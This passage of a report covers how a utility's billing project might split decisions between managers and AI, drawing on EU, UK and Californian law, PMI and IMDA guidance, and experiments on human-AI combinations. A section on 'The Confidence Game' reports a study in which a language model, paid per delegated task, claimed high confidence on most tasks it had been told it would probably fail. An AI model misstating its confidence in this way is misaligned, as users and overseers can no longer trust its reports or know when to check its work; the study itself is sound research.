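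The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A 14-month project that began on 1 October 2026 would close just before the new date. Systems already in use by that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the utility kept the agent for its next project and added performance data in 2028, the agent could lose the exemption.

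Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even for ordinary AI tools. This is a weaker requirement than the original one, which was to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. National law and collective agreements can go further than the AI Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An agreement with the testers' union could therefore keep decisions about assignments with a person even where the Act would not.

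### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies now, and for some decisions it comes closer to requiring a human decision-maker. Under Article 22, an organisation may not normally make a decision about someone solely by automated means, which include profiling, if the decision would have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

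Dismissal has a significant effect, while moving a tester to another part of the system for a day almost certainly does not. Assignments are harder to judge when they affect pay or promotion, perhaps only after being repeated for months.

Since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it has been much less safe to assume that a decision isn't "solely" automated because a manager signs whatever the AI proposes. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a bank refused someone a loan, the Court had to decide whether the agency had made a decision or only prepared one for the bank. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the protection, because the agency could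 have said that it decided nothing, while the bank might have been unable to explain how the agency arrived at the score.

The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it is most relevant when an outside vendor scores an employer's staff. If the employer calculates the score itself, the main issue is whether the manager had a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager needs some real authority as well as formal authority.

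Suppose the AI ranks the ten testers for four places on the launch team, each with a £2,000 bonus. The team leader approves the top four in under a minute, as she has with every earlier ranking. The tester in fifth place could argue that the AI decided who got the bonus. That argument would be much weaker if the team leader had asked why some tasks ran late, considered things the AI didn't know, and sometimes departed from the AI's ranking.

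The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. The main change is that organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they tell the people affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A nominal signature is therefore little help in Britain either. British courts may also take SCHUFA into account, although it does not bind them.

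So the utility could let AI choose British staff for the launch team if it provided those safeguards, but for the Irish testers it would first need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Applying the stricter procedure to everybody is probably simpler than running two for a team of 30. The European rules may change too. The law firm Freshfields reports that a separate package on data and cybersecurity is still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

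### California's law on dismissal and discipline

California has addressed the nominal signature more directly, but for fewer decisions. Its Senate Bill 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

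The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can award further relief.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with outside evidence, such as an employee's work or a supervisor's evaluation, but may also use the data behind the original output. If that data wrongly lists a supplier's delay as a tester's fault, a manager who rereads it could confirm the mistake.

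Task assignment doesn't need this kind of corroboration, but employers may not use an automated system for any purpose that breaks employment or civil rights law. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). When the legislature passed its successor, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

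### Guidance from Singapore and PMI

Singapore's guidance is advisory, unlike the European, British and Californian rules, which bind the organisations they cover. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, and gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also recommends that organisations regularly audit the human oversight.

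This advice covers purchase orders as well as decisions about workers, so it applies to much more of the billing project than the binding rules do. It leaves the organisation to choose the amount above which a payment needs approval.

The project profession now has a text of its own. In June 2026 the Project Management Institute published PMI's *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026), which runs to 275 pages and has the approval of ANSI, the American standards body. Its eight principles are:

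- strategic value
- risk
- governance and compliance
- people and culture
- ethics and professional responsibility
- stakeholder engagement
- optimisation and innovation
- data quality

The five "performance domains" are the areas of practice in which people apply the principles: managing stakeholders' expectations, defining the scope for AI, designing systems for quality and reliability, carrying out strategic AI goals, and managing risk and uncertainty.

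Walch (2026), PMI's director of AI engagement, says in *The New AI Standard* that organisations overseeing AI should specify where human judgement is mandatory and how staff escalate uncertain or incomplete outputs. They should also state who is accountable for decisions that AI has informed. In her view, AI can support a decision but cannot be accountable for it.

She wants organisations to ask, among other questions, "Where is human judgment required?", but she doesn't name the decisions that must stay with people. PMI expects organisations to tailor the practices to their own team and context. That is reasonable for a standard meant to cover projects as different as a hospital wing and a payroll system, but two organisations could follow it and divide the same decision differently between people and AI.

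Pirozzi (2026) predicts in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management* that managing AI-enabled work without reference to a recognised standard will "increasingly be indefensible". He contributed to PMI's standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. PMI developed the standard through a voluntary consensus process, and projects have no general legal duty to follow it, but a client could make it binding in practice by writing it into a contract.

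### Assigning a task in two ways

The billing agent was to assign routine tasks, and the team leader would check the assignments daily and could change them. Two versions of the agent could come under different rules even if they showed the team leader the same screen. One version matches tasks to people using a list of skills and a calendar. The other also scores each tester on how many past tasks they finished on time and how many faults they missed.

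| Text | By skill and availability | By past individual performance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding; high-risk duties from December 2027) | Probably not high-risk for short, routine tasks | High-risk; the Article 6(3) exemption is unavailable because the agent profiles workers |
| GDPR, Article 22 (binding) | Unlikely to apply, because each assignment has a small effect | May apply if assignments affect pay or careers and the leader's review is nominal |
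| UK data protection law (binding) | The safeguards for significant automated decisions are unlikely to apply | The agent may decide if those safeguards are in place |
| California's SB 947 (binding from July 2027) | No human corroboration needed | None for the assignment, but needed if the employer relies primarily on the score to discipline or dismiss |
| IMDA (advice) | Later checks may be enough, since assignments are easy to reverse | Suggests approval where the stakes are high |
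| PMI (voluntary standard) | The utility decides where human judgement is mandatory | The same |

The first version keeps its advantage only if the skills list stays simple. Team leaders should enter the skills, for example by recording that a tester can check direct debits. If the agent infers skills from the quality of someone's earlier work, it is evaluating their performance. Use of the assignment log should also be limited, because a manager who later feeds it to an AI tool to compare testers' speed is monitoring them.

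The second version might assign work better, since past performance can reveal strengths that a skills list misses. But it could also penalise the tester who understands the old tariff table. Her tasks are the hardest and often run late. Her score falls because it counts the delays without accounting for the difficulty, and the agent stops offering her the work that leads to the launch team.

The utility can keep most of the benefit by having the agent list everyone who is qualified and free, in alphabetical order, and letting the team leader choose. She may consider past performance herself, subject to ordinary employment and equality law, and she knows why the tariff work runs late. The skills-based agent can go on assigning people directly to routine tasks, but a person should fill the four places on the launch team.

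## Test who decides better: the manager, the AI or both

The scores for loss, reversibility, ambiguity and timing suggest how much care a decision needs. They don't show whether the billing project's manager or its AI system is better at deciding which change requests to approve. Having the AI recommend and the manager decide doesn't avoid this question, because experiments have found that, on average, such pairs do worse than the better of the two would alone.

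### When two are worse than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. The experiments used different measures, so the review expressed the differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely results vary. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

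One set of experiments in the pool shows how both results can be true. AI advice raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the same researchers used the same set-up with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

The difference between birds and hotel reviews fits a wider pattern. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between set options and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, although the gain rests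 on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the billing project's manager would on a change request. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

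All of this research predates current AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two was better alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, though the analysis can't show that the division was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

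The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks, so the utility can't use the averages to decide who should approve a change request. They do show that it needs to test the AI alone, as well as managers with and without AI advice. If it tests only the managers, it will probably find that the advice helps, but it won't learn whether the AI would have done better alone.

### Finding the cases to automate

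Even a fair test with one overall winner can mislead, because the AI may be reliable on some requests and little better than a coin toss on others. Selective automation means letting the AI decide the cases on which it is reliable and sending the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, developed a method for finding those cases. It is simplest for decisions with two possible answers, and has four steps:

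1. **Calibrate the AI.** The AI gives each case a probability, *x*, that the answer is yes. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answer really is yes in 80% of the cases it rates at 0.8. If they aren't, the designer replaces each score with the actual share of yes answers among past cases that had similar scores.
2. **Measure people.** People decide a large number of cases after seeing *x*. Their accuracy at each value of *x* is called V(*x*).
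3. **Work out the AI's accuracy.** Deciding alone, the AI answers yes when *x* is above 0.5 and is right with probability *x*. Otherwise it answers no and is right with probability 1 − *x*. Its accuracy is therefore max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two.
4. **Compare.** The AI decides wherever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than V(*x*), and people decide everywhere else.

Suppose managers who see a probability of 0.9 from the AI make the right decision 82% of the time. The AI would be right 90% of the time, so it should decide those cases. If managers who see 0.55 are right 65% of the time, they should keep those cases, because the AI would be right in only 55% of them.

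A perfectly rational manager who sees the AI's assessment would never decide worse than the AI, since she could always copy it. So apart from saving her time, automating the decision helps only because real managers don't use the assessment as well as they could.

The same curve indicates how much of the assessment to show people. For example, two equally common groups of cases might have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If people see the exact figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they see only the average probability, 0.5, their accuracy is V(0.5). When V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), people are at least as accurate with the exact figures as with the average.

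All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the signal conveys, not on how the system words it or on the mixture of cases behind it. If that holds, a single experiment is enough to predict the results of untested arrangements.

### The test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024 they recruited 1,501 people in the United States online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, earning 35 cents per correct answer and the chance of a further prize. Participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could look things up, and learned the right answer after each judgment.

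Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. The gap was much larger at some of the AI's probabilities. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had copied it. Those two values became the cut-offs, with people deciding the statements in between and the AI deciding the rest.

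The researchers then used V to predict the accuracy of five arrangements. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
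| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. The largest error was for people who worked without the assessment. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. This violates the method's assumption, but not by enough to change which arrangement was best.

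Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest, was about 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's exact assessment. Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases left to them made no measurable difference. But when people decided every case, seeing the assessment raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as giving exact probabilities. A project could therefore start with a three-level signal for decisions that must stay with people.

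Participants fell short mainly because they trusted their own knowledge too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to accuracy, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the tendency to give the AI too little weight. Participants also spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to their judgement.

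More practice might help, as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues, starting from the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The fact-checkers' accuracy hardly changed even though they received feedback after every statement, but they had less than an hour of practice. Managers might still learn over several months.

### What a newer model changes

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024 but is now well behind. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, which could also search the web. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities the same way they had responded to GPT-4o's.

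Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best split between Sol and people was right 86.7% of the time and sent 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% in the best split with GPT-4o. Involving people improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point, down from about 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Most of the statements still going to people were near the cut-offs, where people were only slightly better than the AI. If people had made every decision after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would have been 83.0%, more than three points lower than Sol alone.

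No one worked with Sol, so the figures for people are predictions. People might trust a newer model more, which would make them more accurate than predicted when they see its assessment. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so Sol may be more accurate than its score indicates.

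The utility's measured division between people and AI therefore applies to one version of the AI. As the AI improves, keeping a manager in every decision can do more harm, even if the manager gets no worse. But fact-checking relies on public information, which a stronger model with web access can find. A better model would still lack what a supplier told the billing project's manager by phone.

### The test with radiologists

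Radiologists resemble project managers more closely than online participants do, because they are professionals and often have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, both, or neither.

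The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did shift their own estimates towards the predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

Two mistakes explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two readings as independent when both came from the same X-ray. A project manager could easily make the second mistake. Suppose the billing project's manager and the forecasting system both expect the transfer of customer records to finish on time, and both rely on the same progress report from a supplier. If the report is wrong, both forecasts are wrong, so their agreement shouldn't reassure anyone.

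Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI, so better training could change how cases should be divided.

Both experiments support dividing the cases between people and AI rather than giving people AI advice on all of them. In uncertain cases, the AI's assessment did fact-checkers no harm but misled radiologists. Fact-checkers got poor results because they overrated themselves, and radiologists because they underrated the AI. One possible reason is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their abilities but trust advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown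 DGP*, also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight, so the tendency isn't limited to medicine.

In the radiology results, AI made decisions worse for some X-rays. This also counts against a principle in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025). The paper proposes choosing the AI's role according to a task's risk and complexity, but argues that there is no justification for people to work entirely without AI, because this would waste a valuable resource. It also cites healthcare research in which it was sometimes best not to use AI at all for patients of intermediate risk. The utility should therefore test its managers both with and without the AI's assessment.

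### Six hundred change requests

Suppose the utility has records of 600 change requests from earlier projects. A panel of experienced staff first decides whether each request should have been approved. The AI then receives only the documents that existed on the day of each request and estimates the probability that approval would be right. Managers who didn't work on those projects see the same documents and the AI's estimate, and decide whether to approve.

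The AI is confident about 360 requests, or 60% of them, and unsure about the other 240.

| Who decides | 360 confident cases | 240 uncertain cases | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who see the AI's estimate | 84% | 70% | 78.4% |
| AI alone | 92% | 61% | 79.6% |
| AI on confident cases, managers on the rest | 92% | 70% | 83.2% |

Each figure in the last column is a weighted average. For the split, it is 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 70 = 83.2. Splitting the cases gets about 29 more requests right than leaving them all to the managers, and it gives the managers 360 fewer requests to decide. If the utility had compared only the overall scores for managers and AI, which differ by 1.2 points, it might have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

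The table omits one arrangement, in which managers decide the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's estimate. If they get 73% of those cases right, the utility should hide the estimate in those cases, and the split would reach 84.4% accuracy.

A cut-off that suits these 600 requests may partly reflect luck. It would be safer to choose the cut-off using 400 of them and check it on the other 200, as the fact-checking researchers did when they tested their predictions on new participants.

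### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, every mistake has counted the same. Now suppose that wrongly approving a request costs the billing project £40,000 on average, because developers have to undo the work, while wrongly refusing one costs £5,000 in lost benefit.

Let *p* be the probability that approving a request would do harm. Approving it has an expected cost of £40,000 × *p*, and refusing it has an expected cost of £5,000 × (1 − *p*). Approval is cheaper when

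40,000*p* < 5,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* < 5,000 / 45,000, or about 11%.

Approving a request with a 15% probability of harm would be the right decision 85% of the time, but would have an expected cost of £6,000, compared with £4,250 for refusing it. The radiology study expresses the same rule as odds. A radiologist should act on a suspected condition once the odds that it is present exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed case. In the billing project, that ratio is £5,000 to £40,000, so the threshold is odds of one to eight, or a probability of one in nine.

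Costs can reverse the result of an accuracy test. On the 360 confident requests, the AI makes about 29 mistakes and the managers about 58. If all the AI's mistakes were wrong approvals, they would cost £1.16 million. If all the managers' mistakes were wrong refusals, they would cost £290,000, even though there were twice as many. Real mistakes would be a mixture of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so the utility has to count the two separately. It can then use the same method with average cost in place of accuracy, and let the AI decide wherever its average cost is lower.

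The calculation should also include the manager's time. If reviewing a request takes an hour and costs £60, a review can't pay for itself when *p* is 0.1%, because automatic approval has an expected cost of only £40. At 8% the expected cost is £3,200, so a review that reduced it by even 2% would save £64, which is more than the review costs.

### Few cases, late results and refused requests

Fact-checking suits this method unusually well. The first stage alone produced 45,030 judgements, each with two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. Projects have far fewer cases, and the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 come from people judging statements, so a project team can use the procedure but not those cut-offs.

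Small samples make the result unreliable. In the invented test, the managers led by nine points on the 240 uncertain requests, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. With 60 requests, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same lead could be due to chance. The utility can pool several projects to get more cases, but the cases will be less alike. The AI might give the same score to a request for a new invoice layout and a request to change how the system stores bank details, while managers might judge one well and the other poorly.

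The method can't help with a decision like going live, which the billing project will make only once. Forecasts are more promising, because a tolerance turns them into yes-or-no questions. The utility could take 80 completed stages from past projects, give the AI and the managers only the records available halfway through each stage, and ask them whether the stage would exceed its budget by more than 5%. That would test who should warn of overruns, though not who estimates the final cost better.

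Some results also arrive too late for the project to use. Testing the AI on old projects avoids the wait, but the AI may have access to what happened next. The fact-checking researchers worried that Sol might find the official answers on the web, although its many errors suggested that it hadn't relied on them. The risk is greater for a company whose AI can search old project folders, where it may read in a closing report that a particular change was a disaster. For the test, the utility has to block the AI's access to every document dated after the decision.

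Refused requests are harder to assess because nobody carried them out, so no record shows whether they would have worked. If the utility tests the AI only on approved requests, it learns nothing about the refused ones, which probably differ. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises in medicine when doctors order a follow-up test only for patients who already look ill.

The radiology study avoided this problem by asking five experienced chest specialists to assess all the patients. The researchers averaged the specialists' probabilities for each condition and counted the condition as present if the average was above 50%. The utility's panel could do the same for all 600 requests, without knowing what the original manager decided or what the AI estimated. However, comparing decisions with the panel's only measures agreement with experienced people. If the panel's members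 habitually refuse anything that would delay a launch, managers with the same habit will score better and an AI that spots a worthwhile delay will score worse.

### Whether to believe the AI's confidence

Selective automation uses the AI's confidence to divide cases between the AI and managers, so errors in that confidence can send cases to the wrong decision-maker. Ordinary miscalibration is fairly easy to correct. If the AI gave 50 past requests a 90% probability of being worth approving and only 38 were, the utility should treat a 90% score as 76% and check whether managers decide those requests better than the AI. The correction may become inaccurate when the work changes, for instance after launch, so the utility will need to check it again.

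How the confidence figure is produced also matters. The fact-checking researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. They couldn't easily do this with Sol, so they prompted it to give a probability, and its answers often appeared rounded. Most managers who use a general-purpose assistant will have only this second kind of figure.

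An AI's stated confidence figure is even less trustworthy if the AI benefits from sounding sure. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an agent that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and can report either. The user can delegate the task or do it herself at greater cost, and the outcome affects whether she trusts the agent next time.

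They prove that honest reporting can't be a stable outcome of this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a "high" report. An agent with a poor chance of success could then claim a good one, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. An agent may sometimes have a reason to understate its chances instead, because the user sees results only for the tasks she delegates. If it expects to fail, it can protect its reputation by not getting the task.

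Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that its reports eliminated 68% of the gain from delegating, and that 71% of this loss would remain even for the shrewdest user. A user can learn that "high" means a success rate of, say, 60%, but if the agent reports "high" for easy and difficult tasks alike, she can't tell which ones to do herself.

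The experiment gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so it doesn't show how often agents exaggerate in ordinary use. The billing project could create a similar incentive by accident, for example if the vendor charged for each request the AI decided, or if someone configured the agent to refer as few requests as possible to the manager. The utility should avoid such incentives and base its cut-offs on recorded results. It can also have the AI record an answer to every request that goes to a manager, without acting on it. The panel can then check those answers too, so the AI's mistakes would be found even if it understated its confidence.

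## Settle who has the final say and who answers for it

A test on old change requests measures how well the managers and the AI decide with what each knows at the time. It doesn't show how acting on the result might change what they know. The billing project's manager phones suppliers and asks their other customers about them because she has to choose a supplier. If the AI system chose instead, she would have less reason to make those calls, and within a few months she might know little beyond what is in the purchasing records.

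### A model of authority and effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this problem by adapting Aghion and Tirole's economic model of authority. In the original model, a superior and a subordinate both work to find out what the options are worth. The adapted version replaces the superior's research with an AI system. The organisation first gives the final say to either the manager or the AI. The manager then decides how hard to work at learning about the options. The side without the final say reports what it has found, and the other side chooses.

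The model uses four quantities:

- **E** is the probability that the AI finds out what the options are worth, and so identifies the best one for the organisation.
- **e** is the manager's effort, measured as the probability that she finds out. More effort costs her more.
- **α** is what the organisation gains from the manager's preferred option, as a share of what it gains from its own.
- **β** is what the manager gains from the organisation's preferred option, as a share of what she gains from her own.

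Suppose the manager prefers a supplier she has worked with before. If α is 0.9, her favourite is worth 90% as much to the utility as the best supplier. If β is 0.5, the best supplier is worth half as much to her as her favourite, perhaps because she would have to teach its staff how the utility works.

Let each side gain 1 from its own preferred option and nothing if the project chooses no option. The organisation's expected gain is then:

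- αe + (1 − e)E if the manager has the final say
- E + (1 − E)αe if the AI has the final say

In the first case, a manager who knows the options picks her favourite, and one who doesn't know them follows the AI's recommendation. In the second, the AI picks the option the organisation prefers if it has found that option, and otherwise accepts the manager's recommendation.

Her effort depends on how much she gains from knowing the options. When she has the final say, knowing them gives her 1 instead of the βE she could expect from following the AI. When the AI has the final say, her knowledge matters only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If effort e reduces her payoff by e²/2, she chooses e = 1 − βE in the first case and e = 1 − E in the second. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder under the AI's authority than under her own.

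With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| AI's chance of success (E) | Her effort if she decides | Her effort if AI decides | Organisation's gain if she decides | Organisation's gain if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | – | 0.900 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

When the manager decides, raising the AI's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 gains the organisation nothing, because she puts in less effort and this cancels the improvement. When the AI's chance of success is 0.95, it should have the final say, even though the manager then knows almost nothing about the options.

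### Where the AI should take over

Substituting the two effort levels into the organisation's gains shows that AI authority is better when

1 − 2α + αβ + (α − β)E > 0.

With the numbers above, this becomes −0.35 + 0.4E > 0, so the AI should take over once E exceeds 0.875.

Athey and colleagues give a much simpler condition for this case, 1 ≥ αβ, but it doesn't follow from their payoffs. Neither α nor β can exceed 1, so the condition always holds, and the AI would always get the final say. Yet at E = 0.3 their equations give a payoff of 0.81 under human authority and 0.741 under AI authority. The mistake comes from a ratio of the two effort levels that is inverted in the paper. Anyone who uses the model should calculate the payoffs directly.

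More surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that the organisation gets 0.9 with no AI, which is more than either arrangement gives it at E = 0.3 or 0.6. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better without an imperfect AI. In this example, the most common arrangement, in which a manager decides with an AI's help, is never the best of the three. It beats having no AI only when E is above 0.9, and at those values letting the AI decide is better still.

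This result depends heavily on the manager's motivation. In the example, a manager without AI works so hard that she is certain to learn everything, which no real manager does. If she gains only 0.5 from her favourite option, she puts in half the effort. At E = 0.3, the organisation then gets 0.45 without AI, 0.52 if the AI decides, and 0.555 if the manager decides with the AI's help. So the organisation no longer does better without AI, but when the AI is weak, it still does better if the manager decides than if the AI does.

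### Four types of AI, two of them deliberately worse

Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI by asking who should have the final say and whether the organisation wants the best AI available. **Replacement AI** has the final say, and the organisation wants it to be as good as possible. **Augmentation AI** helps a manager who keeps the final say, and improving it is worthwhile because doing so hardly changes her effort. **Unreliable AI** has the final say, but the organisation deliberately makes it succeed less often so that the manager keeps learning about the options in case it fails. **Antagonistic AI** leaves the final say with the manager but is biased towards options she would dislike, so she works harder to avoid depending on it.

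The last two are hard to recommend to a project. An organisation that secretly gave its managers bad advice would lose their trust when they found out, and some of them would follow the advice before then. The utility could protect the manager's knowledge more simply by giving her time to visit suppliers and asking her what she learned.

The model also leaves out several things that matter in projects. In its basic form, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing, whereas a real system can rank a bad supplier first with great confidence. This makes AI authority look better than it should. The organisation also gets the manager's effort for free, which tilts the comparison towards human authority. Finally, the manager cares only about which option is chosen and how much work it takes her, so the model leaves out professional pride and having to explain a bad choice.

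### Do people work less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested part of this theory on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through an online platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided which applicants had enough mathematical ability to be interviewed. He had built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each applicant's test score.

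He randomly assigned the recruiters an almost perfect AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32.

| | No AI | Bad AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
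| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the bad AI did slightly better than those with the good AI, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference that only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in time is much clearer. The bad AI made recruiters spend longer on each application, though the number of sections they opened hardly changed. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as recruiters with none, so the good AI didn't make them less careful than they would have been alone.

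Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same figures that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who used it made the result about ten points worse. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the treatment was weak and the result only just reached statistical significance. The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the instructions praised the good AI more warmly and recruiters may have reacted to the praise as much as to the 85%.

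Collins's objection shows that losing a manager's effort matters more when that effort would have produced knowledge the AI can't get, such as a supplier's admission on the phone that its best engineer is leaving. The experiment contained nothing like this, and its recruiters took about 20 seconds over each decision. Recruiters working alone were right less often than even the bad AI, so extra effort had little to add.

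The experiment with recruiters also didn't test who should have authority, since the recruiters had the final say in every group. It supports the claim that people adjust their effort to the quality of the AI, but not the claim that they work harder because the decision is theirs. Agarwal and colleagues also found in the fact-checking experiment that confident AI assessments reduced people's effort, but not enough to outweigh the value of the information. For supplier choices, the utility could compare how many references its managers check before and after a change in authority.

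### When skipping the checks is rational

A manager can keep the final say and still leave most of a decision to the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to AI, and how carefully to check the AI's output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The chance that a delegated task ends well is therefore

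pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w,

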